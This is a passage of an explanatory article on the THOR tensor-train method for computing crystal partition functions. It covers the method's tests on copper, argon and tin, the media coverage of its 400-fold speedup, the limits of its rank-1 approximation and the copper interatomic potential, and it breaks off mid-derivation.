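# THOR's tests on copper, argon and tin, and how its 400-fold speedup was measured

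## What THOR computes and what was reported about it

THOR (Tensors for High-dimensional Object Representation) is a method for computing the thermodynamics of crystals. It calculates how much energy a solid holds at a given temperature, how much pressure it exerts at a given volume, and which crystal structure it adopts. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of New Mexico developed it. Physicists usually calculate these properties by simulating the motion of the atoms. THOR instead evaluates an integral from Josiah Willard Gibbs's statistical mechanics of around 1900. The integral has so many dimensions that calculating it directly seemed impossible.

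News reports in early 2026 said THOR handled copper, argon under extreme pressure and a change of crystal structure in tin more than 400 times faster than simulation, with no loss of accuracy. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Truong, Nebgen and colleagues, 2025) had already described all three tests.

### From arrangements of atoms to energy, pressure and phase

Each atom in a crystal has a site where it would sit if nothing disturbed it. Heat moves the atoms off their sites, and each arrangement of atoms has a potential energy U. Arrangements with higher energy occur less often, and their relative weight at temperature T is the Boltzmann factor, exp(-U/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. An arrangement 0.1 electronvolt above the minimum has about 2% of the minimum's weight at 300 K and about 14% at 600 K.

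The partition function Q is the total of these weights over every state the system can be in, with the motion of the atoms included. For N identical atoms it splits into two parts:

$$Q = \frac{Z}{N!\,\Lambda^{3N}}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-U(\mathbf{q})/kT}\, d\mathbf{q}$$

Here **q** stands for the 3N coordinates of the N atoms. The length Λ depends only on temperature and atomic mass and accounts for the atoms' motion. The factor N! corrects for counting identical atoms as if they were distinguishable. The configurational integral, Z, contains everything that depends on the forces between atoms.

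Anyone who knows Z can read off the rest:

$$F = -kT \ln Q, \qquad E = \tfrac{3}{2}NkT - \frac{\partial \ln Z}{\partial \beta}, \qquad P = kT\,\frac{\partial \ln Z}{\partial V}$$

with β = 1/kT. E is the internal energy, P the pressure and V the volume. F is the Helmholtz free energy, which decides which phase is stable at fixed volume. Adding PV turns it into the Gibbs free energy G, which decides the same thing at fixed pressure. The derivatives need no special machinery: Truong and colleagues compute Z at two nearby temperatures to get the energy and at two nearby volumes to get the pressure, shrinking the steps until the answers settle.

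For a single atom moving along one line on a spring of stiffness κ, Z = √(2πkT/κ). The average potential energy is kT/2, whatever the stiffness, but the free energy contains the logarithm of κ, and the pressure depends on how κ changes with volume. A crystal well below its melting point behaves roughly like 3N coupled springs, so a method can get the springs somewhat wrong and still produce the right thermal energy. Pressure is more sensitive to such errors. Alexandrov and Petsev, who both worked on the original paper, found this pattern when they tried the 2025 method on two alloys in *TT-SCHA for Thermodynamics of Binary Alloys* (2026). Its energies were good, but its pressures were unreliable.

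The free energy matters most when a substance can crystallize in more than one way. *A Novel NPT Thermodynamic Integration Scheme to Derive Rigorous Gibbs Free Energies* (De Witte, Braeckevelt and colleagues, 2026) explains that ice has over 20 known crystalline phases, and that the stable one at a given temperature and pressure is the one with the lowest Gibbs free energy. The paper's other example is a cesium lead iodide being studied for solar cells. Only its black phase has the useful optical and electronic properties, and at room conditions that phase soon turns into an inactive yellow one. Soft springs lower the free energy, and they lower it more as the temperature rises, so a structure that is less stable at low temperature can become the stable one on heating. This is how white tin replaces gray tin as the stable form.

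### Why direct integration fails

The textbook way to compute an integral is to lay a grid over the region, evaluate the function at every grid point and add up the results. In one dimension, 100 points may be enough. The same spacing takes 10,000 points in two dimensions, and each further dimension multiplies the number of points by 100. Truong and colleagues consider 100 dimensions with 100 points in each, which needs 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ evaluations. A computer that performs a trillion operations a second would need more than 10¹⁸⁸ seconds, or about 10¹⁷⁰ times the age of the universe.

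Better hardware would not make this calculation feasible. A machine a billion times faster would only reduce the exponent from 188 to 179. A coarser grid of ten points per dimension would still need 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations, and 100 dimensions describe only a tiny crystal, since 34 atoms already have 102 coordinates. The conventional cubic cell of copper holds four atoms, so a block four cells long on each side has 256 atoms and 768 coordinates. The mathematician Richard Bellman named this exponential growth in the number of evaluations the curse of dimensionality. Choosing points at random avoids the grid, but the Boltzmann factor is practically zero unless all the atoms are near their sites at once, and random points almost never meet that condition.

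### What simulation gives easily and what it does not

Molecular dynamics (MD) avoids computing the integral directly by simulating how the atoms move. It starts from some arrangement, computes the force on each atom, advances all the atoms by a tiny fraction of a picosecond, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. If the temperature is held steady, a long enough run visits arrangements in proportion to their Boltzmann factors, so plain averages over the run give the energy and the pressure. Monte Carlo simulation reaches the same averages by making random trial moves and accepting or rejecting each one according to the change in energy.

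The free energy is harder to compute because it depends on the sum of all the configurations' weights, whereas a simulation only samples configurations in proportion to their weights. Similarly, a fair opinion poll can estimate the average age in a country but not the country's population, however many people it interviews. Menon, Lysogorskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Automated free energy calculation from atomistic simulations*, give this sampling limitation as one reason why calculating free energies is far from trivial.

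Thermodynamic integration supplies the missing total by starting from a system whose total is known. For a solid this is often an Einstein crystal, in which each atom hangs on its own spring and ignores the others, so that Z has an exact formula. The physicist then blends the two energy functions, U(λ) = (1-λ)U_ref + λU_real, and turns the dial λ from 0 to 1. At each setting, the slope of the free energy is an ordinary average that a simulation can deliver. Adding up the slopes gives the difference:

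$$F_{\text{real}} = F_{\text{ref}} + \int_0^1 \langle U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{ref}} \rangle_\lambda \, d\lambda$$

The angle brackets denote the average over a run at one value of λ. The basic method needs a separate simulation for each of a series of λ values. Menon and colleagues reduced the computation by changing λ continuously during one run and then reversing the change, so that the energy dissipated by changing it quickly cancels between the two directions. A further sweep extends the result to other temperatures. Finding a phase boundary still requires these calculations for both phases at many pressures. The boundary lies where the two Gibbs free energies cross, and small errors in either can shift it considerably.

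For a given formula for U, thermodynamic integration converges on the exact classical free energy as the runs get longer and the simulated crystal gets bigger, so the Los Alamos press release can mislead when it calls MD and Monte Carlo "approximate methods". A careful user can measure the remaining errors. For iron, Menon and colleagues found that 3,000 atoms brought the finite-size error down to 0.01 millielectronvolts per atom, and that a 50-picosecond switch gave a precision of 0.1 millielectronvolts per atom. THOR has no sampling noise, but it approximates the Boltzmann factor with a simplified form, and longer computation does not remove the resulting error, so simulation is the reference in the three tests.

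### The three tests

Both routes compute U with an interatomic potential, a formula or trained model that takes the positions of the atoms and returns their energy. The simplest potentials add up a contribution from each pair of atoms. Metals need more than that, because the strength of a bond depends on how many other neighbors an atom has. The copper potential in the THOR tests is a "tight-binding" formula that accounts for this. The tin potential, which uses the modified embedded-atom method (MEAM), also accounts for the directions in which the neighbors lie. For argon, Truong and colleagues trained a neural network called HIP-NN on quantum-chemical calculations.

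| Material | Conditions | Interatomic potential | Quantity compared with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Face-centered cubic crystal at 8.94, 9.21 and 9.49 g/cm³ | Tight-binding formula | Internal energy and pressure as temperature varies |
| Argon | Face-centered cubic crystal at 3.23, 3.35 and 3.48 g/cm³ | HIP-NN neural network | Internal energy and pressure as temperature varies |
| Tin | Gray (α) and white (β) phases, 0 to 2 GPa, 100 to 600 K | MEAM formula | Temperature at which the stable phase changes, at each pressure |

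For copper and argon, ordinary MD averages were enough for the comparison. Tin was the only test that required thermodynamic integration, so it was the one where THOR could save the most computing time.

In each comparison, THOR and the simulation used the same potential, so agreement means that THOR computed the integral correctly for that potential. None of the three comparisons was with a laboratory measurement, so they don't test whether the potentials describe real copper or tin.

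### The publication and news record

Truong and colleagues posted their preprint on 27 May 2025. *Physical Review Materials* published the paper on 27 August, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Breakthrough Finally Cracks Century-Old Physics Problem* (2025). Truong and colleagues changed the abstract slightly for the journal, specifying that the copper and argon results are for high pressures, in the gigapascal range (one gigapascal is about 10,000 atmospheres). In both versions, they limit the method to crystals of identical particles.

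The publicity began on 15 September 2025 with Los Alamos National Laboratory's *AI tensor network-based computational framework cracks a 100-year-old physics challenge* (2025). Later reports took the phrases "seconds rather than thousands of hours", "without loss of accuracy" and "more than 400 times faster" from this release, which does not mention the restriction to identical atoms. The next day the University of New Mexico (2025) issued nearly the same text under the same title, adding an account of how the project started. Boian Alexandrov, who led the work at Los Alamos, had described his team's numerical methods to Dimiter Petsev, a chemical engineer at the university, and Petsev thought the configurational integral would make a good test problem. SciTechDaily ran the university's text on 12 October.

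ScienceDaily published its version on 15 March 2026, which made a paper from the previous summer look new. Machine Herald's *Los Alamos THOR Framework Uses Tensor Networks* (2026), written by the language model Claude Opus 4.6, appeared four days later and covers the same three materials and the same speed figure. No known report from January to March 2026 includes a new test. New materials appeared only in November 2026, in the alloy study by Alexandrov and Petsev.

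The releases quote Duc Truong, the paper's lead author, as saying that the work replaces "century-old simulations and approximations" with "a first-principles calculation". News reports repeated the line, but it needs correcting. The integral is more than a century old, but computer simulation of atoms dates from the 1950s. In materials science, "first principles" normally means a calculation from quantum mechanics with no fitted parameters, and the copper and tin tests used fitted formulas for the energy. THOR does the statistical step from first principles, calculating the thermodynamics from a given energy function.

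### In what sense the method is "AI"

The releases call the method "THOR AI", a name that does not appear in the paper's abstract. The method uses a tensor train, which represents an enormous table of numbers as a chain of small matrices, one for each index of the table. Here the table holds the values of the Boltzmann factor on the grid. The method computes a small selection of the entries and interpolates the rest from them. This is numerical compression, a linear algebra technique. It involves no training data, and the calculation for tin reuses nothing from the one for copper.

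There is a case for the label, though a fairly thin one. Approximating a complicated function from a limited number of samples is also what machine learning does, and researchers in that field use tensor networks, the wider family to which tensor trains belong. Los Alamos had also used the label before. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Tensor network approach achieves record yottabyte compression solving neutron transport equations* (2024) presented earlier tensor-train work by Truong, Alexandrov and others, on how neutrons travel through matter, as a use of "artificial intelligence methods". But on so broad a definition, much of ordinary numerical analysis would count as AI too. (The laboratory's website now files the 2025 THOR release under "Super Intelligence". That is the US government's current term for AI of every kind and says nothing about what THOR can do.)

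Of the three tests, only the one on argon used a trained model for the potential. This network was trained on 425 quantum-chemical calculations on clusters of argon atoms, and it computes the energy of an arrangement of atoms, as the fitted formulas did for copper and tin. Truong and colleagues used the same network in the MD runs they checked THOR's argon results against.

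## How the method turns one huge integral into short sums

The calculation begins with a grid around the perfect crystal. For each of the 3N coordinates, Truong and colleagues take an interval centered on the coordinate's value at the lattice site and place n points on it. Choosing one point for every coordinate fixes an arrangement of the atoms, so the grid defines a table F with 3N indices, whose entries are the Boltzmann factors of all these arrangements. The entry in the middle belongs to the perfect crystal. The configurational integral is then approximately a weighted sum over the whole table,

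$$Z \approx \sum_{i_1} w_{i_1}\sum_{i_2} w_{i_2}\cdots \sum_{i_{3N}} w_{i_{3N}}\, F(i_1,i_2,\dots,i_{3N})$$

where the weights w come from an ordinary rule for one-dimensional integration. With 100 points per coordinate, the table for the 256-atom block of copper has 10¹⁵³⁶ entries.

The grid leaves out arrangements in which atoms have traded places. Identical atoms can be assigned to the sites in N! equally likely ways, and the grid covers one of them. This omission causes no error, because the factor N! in the formula for the partition function also drops out.

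### Separating the coordinates

A table of any size is easy to sum if it is a product of functions that each depend on one index. With two indices, F(i₁, i₂) = a(i₁)b(i₂), and the double sum equals the sum over a times the sum over b. If each index takes n values, 2n numbers replace n² entries. If the copper table were such a product, 76,800 numbers would replace its 10¹⁵³⁶ entries. A table of this kind has rank 1, and the probability distribution of each coordinate does not depend on the values of the others.

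Atoms in a crystal push on each other, so their Boltzmann factor is not exactly a product. A tensor train keeps the chain of factors but makes each factor a small matrix:

$$F(i_1,\dots,i_{3N}) \approx G_1(i_1)\,G_2(i_2)\cdots G_{3N}(i_{3N})$$

For any given value of its index, the first factor is a row of r numbers, the last is a column of r numbers, and each one in between is an r × r matrix. Multiplying the chain out gives a single entry of the table. Since each index appears in only one factor, the sums can move inside the product:

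$$Z \approx R_1R_2\cdots R_{3N}, \qquad R_k=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_k(i)$$

The method computes the integral with 3N sums of n terms each, followed by a chain of small matrix multiplications. The work grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, not exponentially.

The method saves work only if the rank r stays small. Alexandrov and Petsev explain that the rank at any cut through the chain is the number of independent couplings between the coordinates on either side of the cut. A tensor train with a large enough rank can represent any table, but for an arbitrary table the required rank grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, and the tensor train then saves nothing.

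### Building the train from a few entries

The usual way of finding the factors needs the complete table. TT-cross needs only a small selection of entries. It extends a formula for ordinary matrices. Pick r rows and r columns of a matrix A, call them R and C, and let P be the r × r block where they cross. Then

$$A \approx C\,P^{-1}R$$

For r = 1, this uses one chosen row and one chosen column, which meet at the pivot. The estimate for an entry is the product of two others, the one in the same row that lies in the chosen column and the one in the same column that lies in the chosen row, divided by the pivot. If the pivot is 8 and the other two entries are 6 and 4, the estimate is 6 × 4 / 8 = 3.

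Núñez Fernández, Ritter and colleagues show in *Learning tensor networks with tensor cross interpolation* (2025) that the formula reproduces the chosen rows and columns exactly, and the whole matrix if it has rank r. For other entries, the error contains the inverse of P, so a nearly singular P can ruin the estimate. The maximum-volume rule therefore selects the rows and columns whose crossing block has the largest determinant in absolute value. Finding the best block in a large matrix would take far too long, so programs use shortcuts. One is to look along a column for the entry with the largest error, then along that entry's row, and so on until neither the row nor the column contains a larger error.

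To apply the cross formula to a table with many indices, TT-cross first treats i₁ as the row number and all the other indices together as a single column number. The formula splits off i₁. Each remaining row is a table with one index fewer, so the same step can split off i₂. Repeating this for the remaining indices gives a tensor train made of fibers of the original table, with inverse pivot matrices between them. This requires computing roughly 3N × n × r² entries, which would be about 300,000 for the copper example at rank 2.

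Mathematicians and chemists had used low-rank formats on difficult integrals before. Sandia Lab News' *Reversing the curse* describes how Prashant Rai and colleagues wrote the energy surfaces of small molecules such as water and formaldehyde as short sums of products, which split the integrals into one- and two-dimensional ones. TT-cross dates from 2010. Núñez Fernández and colleagues tested their version on a rapidly oscillating ten-dimensional integral. Its error fell roughly as 1/N⁴, where N is the number of evaluations, compared with 1/√N for random sampling. Grimm, Staat and Eaves, in *The Integral Decimation Method for Quantum Dynamics and Statistical Mechanics*, construct tensor trains with a different method and use them to calculate the free energy of a model magnet.

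### Why the search can miss the peak

A crystal's Boltzmann factor is much harder to handle than these integrands. If it is appreciable over only a tenth of each coordinate's interval, the chance that a random entry from the copper table lies near the peak is about 10⁻⁷⁶⁸. Entries elsewhere give a search nothing to guide it. Even a search that passes nearby can miss the peak if it falls between grid points. Truong and colleagues report that standard TT-cross often gives large errors or undesirably high ranks on such functions.

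This general difficulty also arises with probability densities in statistics, where *Deep composition of tensor-trains using squared inverse Rosenblatt transports* (2020) points out that building the train requires evaluations where the density is significant. Núñez Fernández and colleagues give an extreme example, a table with only two nonzero entries. If their algorithm starts from one, it never finds the other, because it improves its pivots by small local changes and all the nearby entries are zero. They solve this by supplying both entries as pivots from the start.

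THOR uses the same remedy. In a crystal, the peak is known in advance to lie where every atom sits at its lattice site. Truong and colleagues center the grid there, so the peak falls exactly on a grid point, which they use as the pivot. Their "TT-cross" therefore keeps the cross formula but drops the search, which is the adaptive part of the standard algorithm.

### The rank-1 formula

At rank 1, the block P is a single entry and its determinant is the entry itself. The maximum-volume rule then selects the largest entry in the table, which is the perfect crystal's Boltzmann factor, f̄ = exp(-U₀/kT), where U₀ is the energy of the perfect crystal. Let f_k be the fiber through this entry along coordinate k. For two coordinates, the cross formula gives F(i₁, i₂) ≈ f₁(i₁)f₂(i₂)/f̄. Each further coordinate contributes one more fiber and one more division by f̄, so the complete table becomes

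$$F(i_1,\dots,i_{3N}) \approx \bar f^{\,-(3N-1)}\, f_1(i_1)\,f_2(i_2)\cdots f_{3N}(i_{3N})$$

Every index now stands in a factor of its own, and the huge sum splits into 3N short ones. The result is easier to interpret after taking a factor f̄ out of each fiber. There are 3N fibers and 3N - 1 divisions, so one factor f̄ survives:

$$Z \approx e^{-U_0/kT}\prod_{k=1}^{3N} L_k, \qquad L_k=\int e^{-\Delta U_k(q)/kT}\,dq$$

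Here ΔU_k(q) is the energy needed to move coordinate k by a distance q while every other coordinate stays at its lattice value. The length L_k measures how much room the coordinate has at temperature T.

In a perfect crystal of identical atoms in equivalent positions, any atom will do as the representative. Three fibers are then enough, along x, y and z. In face-centered cubic, body-centered cubic and diamond structures the three directions are equivalent as well, which leaves a single fiber:

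$$Z \approx e^{-U_0/kT}(L_xL_yL_z)^N \quad\text{(general)}, \qquad Z \approx e^{-U_0/kT}L^{3N} \quad\text{(cubic)}$$

The calculation for copper therefore consists of moving one atom along one line and recording the energy at each step. These energies do not depend on temperature, so one scan works for every temperature at that volume, and a scan at a slightly different volume gives the pressure. White tin needs the general form because it is tetragonal, with one axis different from the other two.

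Ning, Gong and colleagues had already published this formula in 2019, in *Solution to the key problem of statistical physics*. They called it the "direct integral approach" and included the reduction to three integrals or one. They derived it without tensors, by treating each one-dimensional integral as an "effective length" and the product of these integrals as an effective volume. The July 2025 version of the THOR paper does not cite them. THOR adds a tensor-train derivation, which identifies the formula as the lowest member of a series and provides a way to go beyond it.

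The earlier work also shows how little computation the formula needs. For solid argon, Gong, Ning and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of two efficient methods for calculating partition functions*, computed 20,000 energies, while nested sampling needed more than 5 billion. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Equation of state of rhenium under high temperatures and pressures*, could even take each energy from a quantum-mechanical calculation. They moved one atom in a 36-atom cell in steps of 0.05 ångström and interpolated between the results.

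### What rank 1 leaves out

In the rank-1 formula, each coordinate vibrates as if all the others were standing still at their lattice sites. Real neighbors move too, and an atom can move more easily when its neighbors move with it. A small example, which is an illustration and does not come from the papers, shows what this does to each thermodynamic quantity. Take two coordinates with the energy

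$$U=\tfrac{\kappa}{2}(q_1^2+q_2^2)-c\,q_1q_2, \qquad \frac{c}{\kappa}=0.5$$

This describes two atoms on a line. A spring of stiffness κ - c ties each of them to its site, and a spring of stiffness c connects them. The exact integral and the rank-1 estimate are

$$Z_{\text{exact}}=\frac{2\pi kT}{\sqrt{\kappa^2-c^2}}, \qquad Z_{\text{rank 1}}=\frac{2\pi kT}{\kappa}, \qquad \frac{Z_{\text{rank 1}}}{Z_{\text{exact}}}=\sqrt{1-\frac{c^2}{\kappa^2}}=0.866$$

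The rank-1 approximation misses 13% of the integral, so the free energy is too high by -kT ln 0.866 = 0.144 kT. The energy is still exact, as it was for the single spring, because the exact and rank-1 integrals are both proportional to T and therefore give the same average potential energy, kT.

The pressure depends on how the two stiffnesses respond to compression:

$$P_{\text{rank 1}}-P_{\text{exact}}=kT\,\frac{\partial}{\partial V}\left[\tfrac12\ln\left(1-\frac{c^2}{\kappa^2}\right)\right]$$

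If κ and c change by the same percentage when the volume changes, the bracket stays constant and the pressure is exact. Otherwise, the pressure is wrong, even if the energy is accurate.

The error persists in a large crystal. A second example is an endless row of identical atoms, each joined to its two neighbors by springs of stiffness K. With its neighbors fixed, an atom moves against a stiffness of 2K. The true vibrations of the row have stiffnesses ranging from almost zero to 4K, with a geometric mean of K. The rank-1 free energy is therefore too high by ½kT ln 2, or 0.347 kT, per atom. At 300 K that is about 9 millielectronvolts per atom, roughly ninety times the precision that Menon and colleagues reached for iron with thermodynamic integration. But the factor of 2 is the same for every K, so if compression changes only K, both the energy and the pressure are exact.

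For any system of coupled springs, using rank 1 is equivalent to replacing the determinant of the stiffness matrix with the product of its diagonal entries. This product is at least as large as the determinant, by Hadamard's inequality, so the rank-1 free energy is never too low. Ning and colleagues present their formula first as an approximation and then, for the configurational integral, as an equality, but the two-spring example shows that the equality does not hold.

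Rank also depends on the choice of coordinates. In the example's original coordinates, the Boltzmann factor of the two springs is an infinite sum of products, each 0.27 times the size of the one before, so no finite rank represents it exactly. If one coordinate instead describes the two atoms moving together and the other describes them moving in opposite directions, the energy has no cross term and rank 1 is exact. Alexandrov and Petsev use this fact in their 2026 method, which works along the natural vibrations of the crystal.

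### Older models with independent atoms

In 1907 Albert Einstein proposed a model that treats the atoms of a solid as independent. It is the basis of the Einstein crystal, which often serves as the reference in thermodynamic integration. In the 1930s John Lennard-Jones and A. F. Devonshire developed a cell theory for dense fluids, in which each molecule moves inside a cage formed by its neighbors, which sit at the centers of their own cells. *Physical Properties of Iron in the Inner Core* describes the version for solids, the particle-in-a-cell model. One atom, the "wanderer", moves through an otherwise perfect lattice, and the 3N-dimensional integral becomes a product of N identical three-dimensional integrals.

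| Model | Calculation for each atom | What it neglects |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein crystal | One spring constant for all three directions | Coupling between atoms, and any departure from a perfect spring |
| Cell theory | One three-dimensional integral over the energy of an atom among fixed neighbors | Coupling between atoms |
| THOR at rank 1, direct integral approach | Three one-dimensional integrals, or one in a cubic crystal | Coupling between atoms, and coupling between the x, y and z motions of the same atom |

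THOR at rank 1 is therefore cell theory with one more simplification. The simplification is mild in a cubic crystal, because symmetry rules out springlike coupling between an atom's own x, y and z motions, so only the departures from perfect springs are affected. Like the particle-in-a-cell model, the direct integral approach moves one atom while all the others stay fixed, so it also neglects correlations between atoms. Tian and colleagues present it as an improvement on that model, whose accuracy they consider limited by this neglect.

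We can therefore learn about rank 1 from tests of cell theory. In *The particle-in-cell model for ab initio thermodynamics*, Gannarelli, Alfè and Gillan compared cell theory with nearly exact calculations for hexagonal iron at the conditions of the Earth's inner core. Cell theory got the average vibration frequency wrong, but the error in the logarithm of the frequency was the same at every volume. Most thermodynamic properties depend on how the frequency changes with volume, so they were accurate. As with the row of springs, the free energy had a constant error per atom, but the pressure was good.

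Cell theory did worse on anharmonic effects, which come from departures from perfect springs. *Physical Properties of Iron in the Inner Core* lists the explicit inclusion of anharmonicity, through the wanderer's large excursions, as an advantage of the model. Gannarelli and colleagues, however, found the model's treatment of anharmonicity unreliable. A likely reason is that the wanderer collides with neighbors that cannot move out of the way, whereas in a real crystal they can. Their results also failed to support the model's earlier prediction that heating strongly changes the proportions of the iron crystal. That prediction had led other researchers to reinterpret how seismic waves travel through the inner core.

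The tests of the direct integral approach itself are weaker than they first appear. Ning and colleagues calculated the energy of 4,000 copper atoms as -13,894.76 electronvolts at 300 K and -13,383.00 at 800 K, against -13,894.96 and -13,383.11 from molecular dynamics. Their energy rises by 0.128 electronvolts per atom between the two temperatures, but atoms on springs of any stiffness, coupled or not, would give 0.129. The match is therefore weak evidence that the formula handles the coupling correctly. They also checked on the carbon molecule C₆₀ that the choice of axes makes no difference, but they compared only internal energies, which would hardly change even if the free energies did.

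Pressure is a harder test. The direct integral approach came within about 2% of molecular dynamics for most of the solid copper states. For argon, with a simple pair potential, Gong and colleagues found average differences between 0.17% and 2.48%, which were smaller at higher densities. Part of this agreement is automatic too. The pressure includes the term -dU₀/dV, the resistance of the motionless lattice to compression, and both calculations derive it from the same potential. This term dominates in a strongly compressed crystal, so even a sizable error in the vibrational part changes the total pressure by only a small percentage.

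### Rigid shifts and the second pivot

Truong and colleagues assume that the Boltzmann factor has a unique dominant peak, but they also state that it has the same value f̄ all along the table's super-diagonal, the entries whose indices are all equal. These statements cannot both be literally true. One step along the super-diagonal moves every coordinate of every atom by the same amount. This shifts the whole crystal rigidly, which does not change the energy in a simulation cell with periodic boundaries. The function therefore has a level ridge rather than a unique peak, and the ridge extends in three directions because the crystal can shift independently along x, y and z.

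The ridge causes little error. Alexandrov and Petsev remove the three rigid shifts before they integrate. At a fixed number of atoms, the shifts contribute a factor that does not depend on volume, apart from a correction whose relative size is about 1/N. In the remaining 3N - 3 dimensions, a crystal well below its melting point has a single peak, so the assumption holds there. The rank-1 formula keeps the shifts and treats them as ordinary vibrations, but they account for only 3 of the 768 dimensions of the copper cell.

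Vibrations in which large regions of the crystal move almost rigidly are a bigger problem, because they are also soft and there are many more of them. In the two-spring example, as c approaches κ, moving both atoms together takes almost no energy and the exact integral grows without limit, but the rank-1 estimate does not change.

Rank 2 makes use of the ridge. For the second pivot, Truong and colleagues take the same crystal with every coordinate shifted by a distance δ. If the chain is cut after coordinate k, the two pivots define a 2 × 2 matrix:

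$$S^k=\begin{pmatrix}\bar f & m_k\\ m_k' & \bar f\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries belong to the original and the shifted crystal, which have the same energy. For m_k, the first k coordinates stay in place and the rest shift; for m_k′, the first k shift and the rest stay. These mixed arrangements tear or squeeze the crystal at the cut, so their Boltzmann factors are smaller. If these factors are negligible, the determinant is f̄², the largest possible for any 2 × 2 block of this table, so the two pivots satisfy the maximum-volume rule without a search.

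The train now has the form

$$F \approx G_1\,M^1\,G_2\,M^2\cdots M^{3N-1}\,G_{3N}, \qquad M^k=(S^k)^{-1}$$

Each interior factor G_k contains four fibers. Coordinate k varies in all of them, and they differ in whether the coordinates before it are shifted and whether those after it are shifted. The inverse matrices M^k join one set of fibers to the next. A higher rank r requires r different shifts and r × r matrices. Of the three test materials, only argon needed rank 2.

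The mixed entries matter more than the argument for choosing the pivots suggests. If they were all exactly zero, in both the matrices and the fibers, the train would split into two separate rank-1 products of equal size, one around each pivot. Z would then double, which would lower the free energy of the whole crystal by kT ln 2, a negligible amount per atom, and leave the energy and pressure unchanged. So apart from effects at the edges of the grid, any real improvement over rank 1 must come from nonzero mixed entries. The choice of δ therefore matters, because a very small shift makes the two pivots almost the same and S^k nearly singular, while a very large one makes the mixed entries vanish.

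Truong and colleagues make a further approximation by treating all the matrices M^k, and all the interior factors, as identical in a cubic crystal. Symmetry justifies this for the unmixed entries, but the mixed entries depend on where the cut falls. If the cut comes after the first coordinate, a mixed arrangement displaces a single atom along one axis relative to the rest, whereas a cut halfway along the chain displaces half the crystal against the other half, which takes far more energy. The entries for these two cuts agree only if both are close to zero.

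The two-spring example shows roughly how much a second pivot can recover. The first pivot is at q₁ = q₂ = 0, and the second shifts both coordinates by δ, measured in units of the thermal width √(kT/κ). The shift raises the energy because springs tie the atoms to their sites. Rank 1 gives 0.866 of the exact integral, while rank 2 gives 0.890 with a shift of one width, 0.923 with two and 0.908 with three. At two widths, the best of these shifts, the free energy is still 0.080 kT too high, a little over half the rank-1 error.

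## Copper compressed by up to six percent

Truong and colleagues calculated copper's internal energy and pressure at three densities over a range of temperatures, and compared both with MD. For copper, the rank-1 formula needs only one scan of one atom at each volume.

The lowest density, 8.94 g/cm³, is that of ordinary copper at room temperature. At the highest, 9.49 g/cm³, the crystal takes up 5.8% less volume, but neighboring atoms are only 2% closer together. The pressures in the table are estimates based on measurements of real copper, not results from the THOR test. Kraus, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic compression of copper to over 450 GPa*, squeezed copper samples with magnetically driven waves at Sandia National Laboratories' Z machine and fitted the formula used here, which gives the pressure at 298 K as a function of density. At the highest density, the uncertainty of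 the fit is about 0.4 GPa.

| Density (g/cm³) | Volume relative to the first row | Edge of the cubic cell (ångströms) | Estimated pressure at 298 K (GPa) | Estimated rise per 100 K at fixed volume (GPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.94 | 1 | 3.614 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 9.21 | 0.971 | 3.579 | 4.2 | 0.65 |
| 9.49 | 0.942 | 3.543 | 9.2 | 0.62 |

The last column uses the Grüneisen parameter γ, which relates the heat added to a solid at fixed volume to the rise in pressure: ΔP = γΔE/V. Kraus and colleagues set γ to 2.0 for uncompressed copper and use a formula that lowers it to about 1.7 at the highest density here. Each classical atom in a crystal takes up about 3k of energy per kelvin, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which gives the rates in the table. The three curves of pressure against temperature should therefore be nearly straight and parallel.

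The pressures in the THOR test are far below any at which solid copper is known to change structure. According to *Unveiling temperature and phase boundaries in laser-driven shocked and released copper* (2025), copper stays face-centered cubic under static compression to 153 GPa at room temperature. Shock compression also heats the metal, and one experiment found a change to a body-centered cubic structure at around 180 GPa. Ramp compression, which raises the pressure without a shock and keeps the sample cooler, has produced no such change even in the terapascal range (thousands of gigapascals).

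### The potential

The copper potential is called SMATB, for "second-moment approximation to tight binding". LAMMPS's *pair_style smatb command*, a manual page for the simulation program that Truong and colleagues used, gives the energy of atom i as a sum over its neighbors j:

$$E_i=\sum_j A\,e^{-p\,(r_{ij}/r_0-1)}-\sqrt{\sum_j \xi^2 e^{-2q\,(r_{ij}/r_0-1)}}$$

Here r_ij is the distance between the two atoms and r₀ the distance between nearest neighbors. The constants A and ξ set the strengths of repulsion and attraction, and p and q set how quickly each fades with distance. Beyond an inner cutoff, polynomials replace the exponentials and go smoothly to zero at an outer cutoff. This smoothness matters for the pressure because, if the interaction stopped abruptly, a slight change of volume could move a whole shell of neighbors across the cutoff and make the energy jump.

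The repulsion is a sum over pairs, but the square root in the attraction makes the potential many-body. In tight-binding theory, electrons hop between atoms, which spreads their energy levels into a band. The band's width is roughly proportional to the square root of the summed squares of the hopping strengths. A wider band binds the atom more strongly, but each additional neighbor adds less than the one before. If all the neighbors are at distance r₀, the first contributes ξ to the attraction and the twelfth only 0.15ξ. In a sum of pair energies, each pair would contribute the same amount however many others there were.

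When THOR moves one atom, the energy of every atom within range changes, because each one's energy includes the moving atom under its square root. Cleri and Rosato (1993), in *Tight-binding potentials for transition metals and alloys*, fitted potentials of this kind that extend to the fifth-nearest neighbors. In a face-centered cubic crystal that is 78 atoms, so with that range each step of the scan changes 79 atomic energies, which still takes very little computation. The square root also couples the motions of two neighbors of the same atom, even if they are too far apart to interact directly, and the rank-1 formula omits that coupling.

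Physicists usually fit the constants to measured properties of the metal, such as its lattice constant and elastic constants. Kallinteris, Papanicolaou and colleagues (1997), in *Tight-binding interatomic potentials based on total-energy calculation*, fitted the constants to calculated total energies instead. Because the usual fit gives the model roughly the density and stiffness of real copper near zero pressure, the measured pressures in the table should be a fair guide to those in the model.

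### Energy and pressure from small steps

With the derivatives of ln Z replaced by differences over a small step, the energy and the pressure are

$$E \approx \tfrac32 NkT-\frac{\ln Z(\beta_2)-\ln Z(\beta_1)}{\beta_2-\beta_1}, \qquad P \approx kT\,\frac{\ln Z(V_2)-\ln Z(V_1)}{V_2-V_1}$$

The volume is fixed in the first formula and the temperature in the second. With the rank-1 formula for a cubic crystal, ln Z = -U₀/kT + 3N ln L, they become, for each atom,

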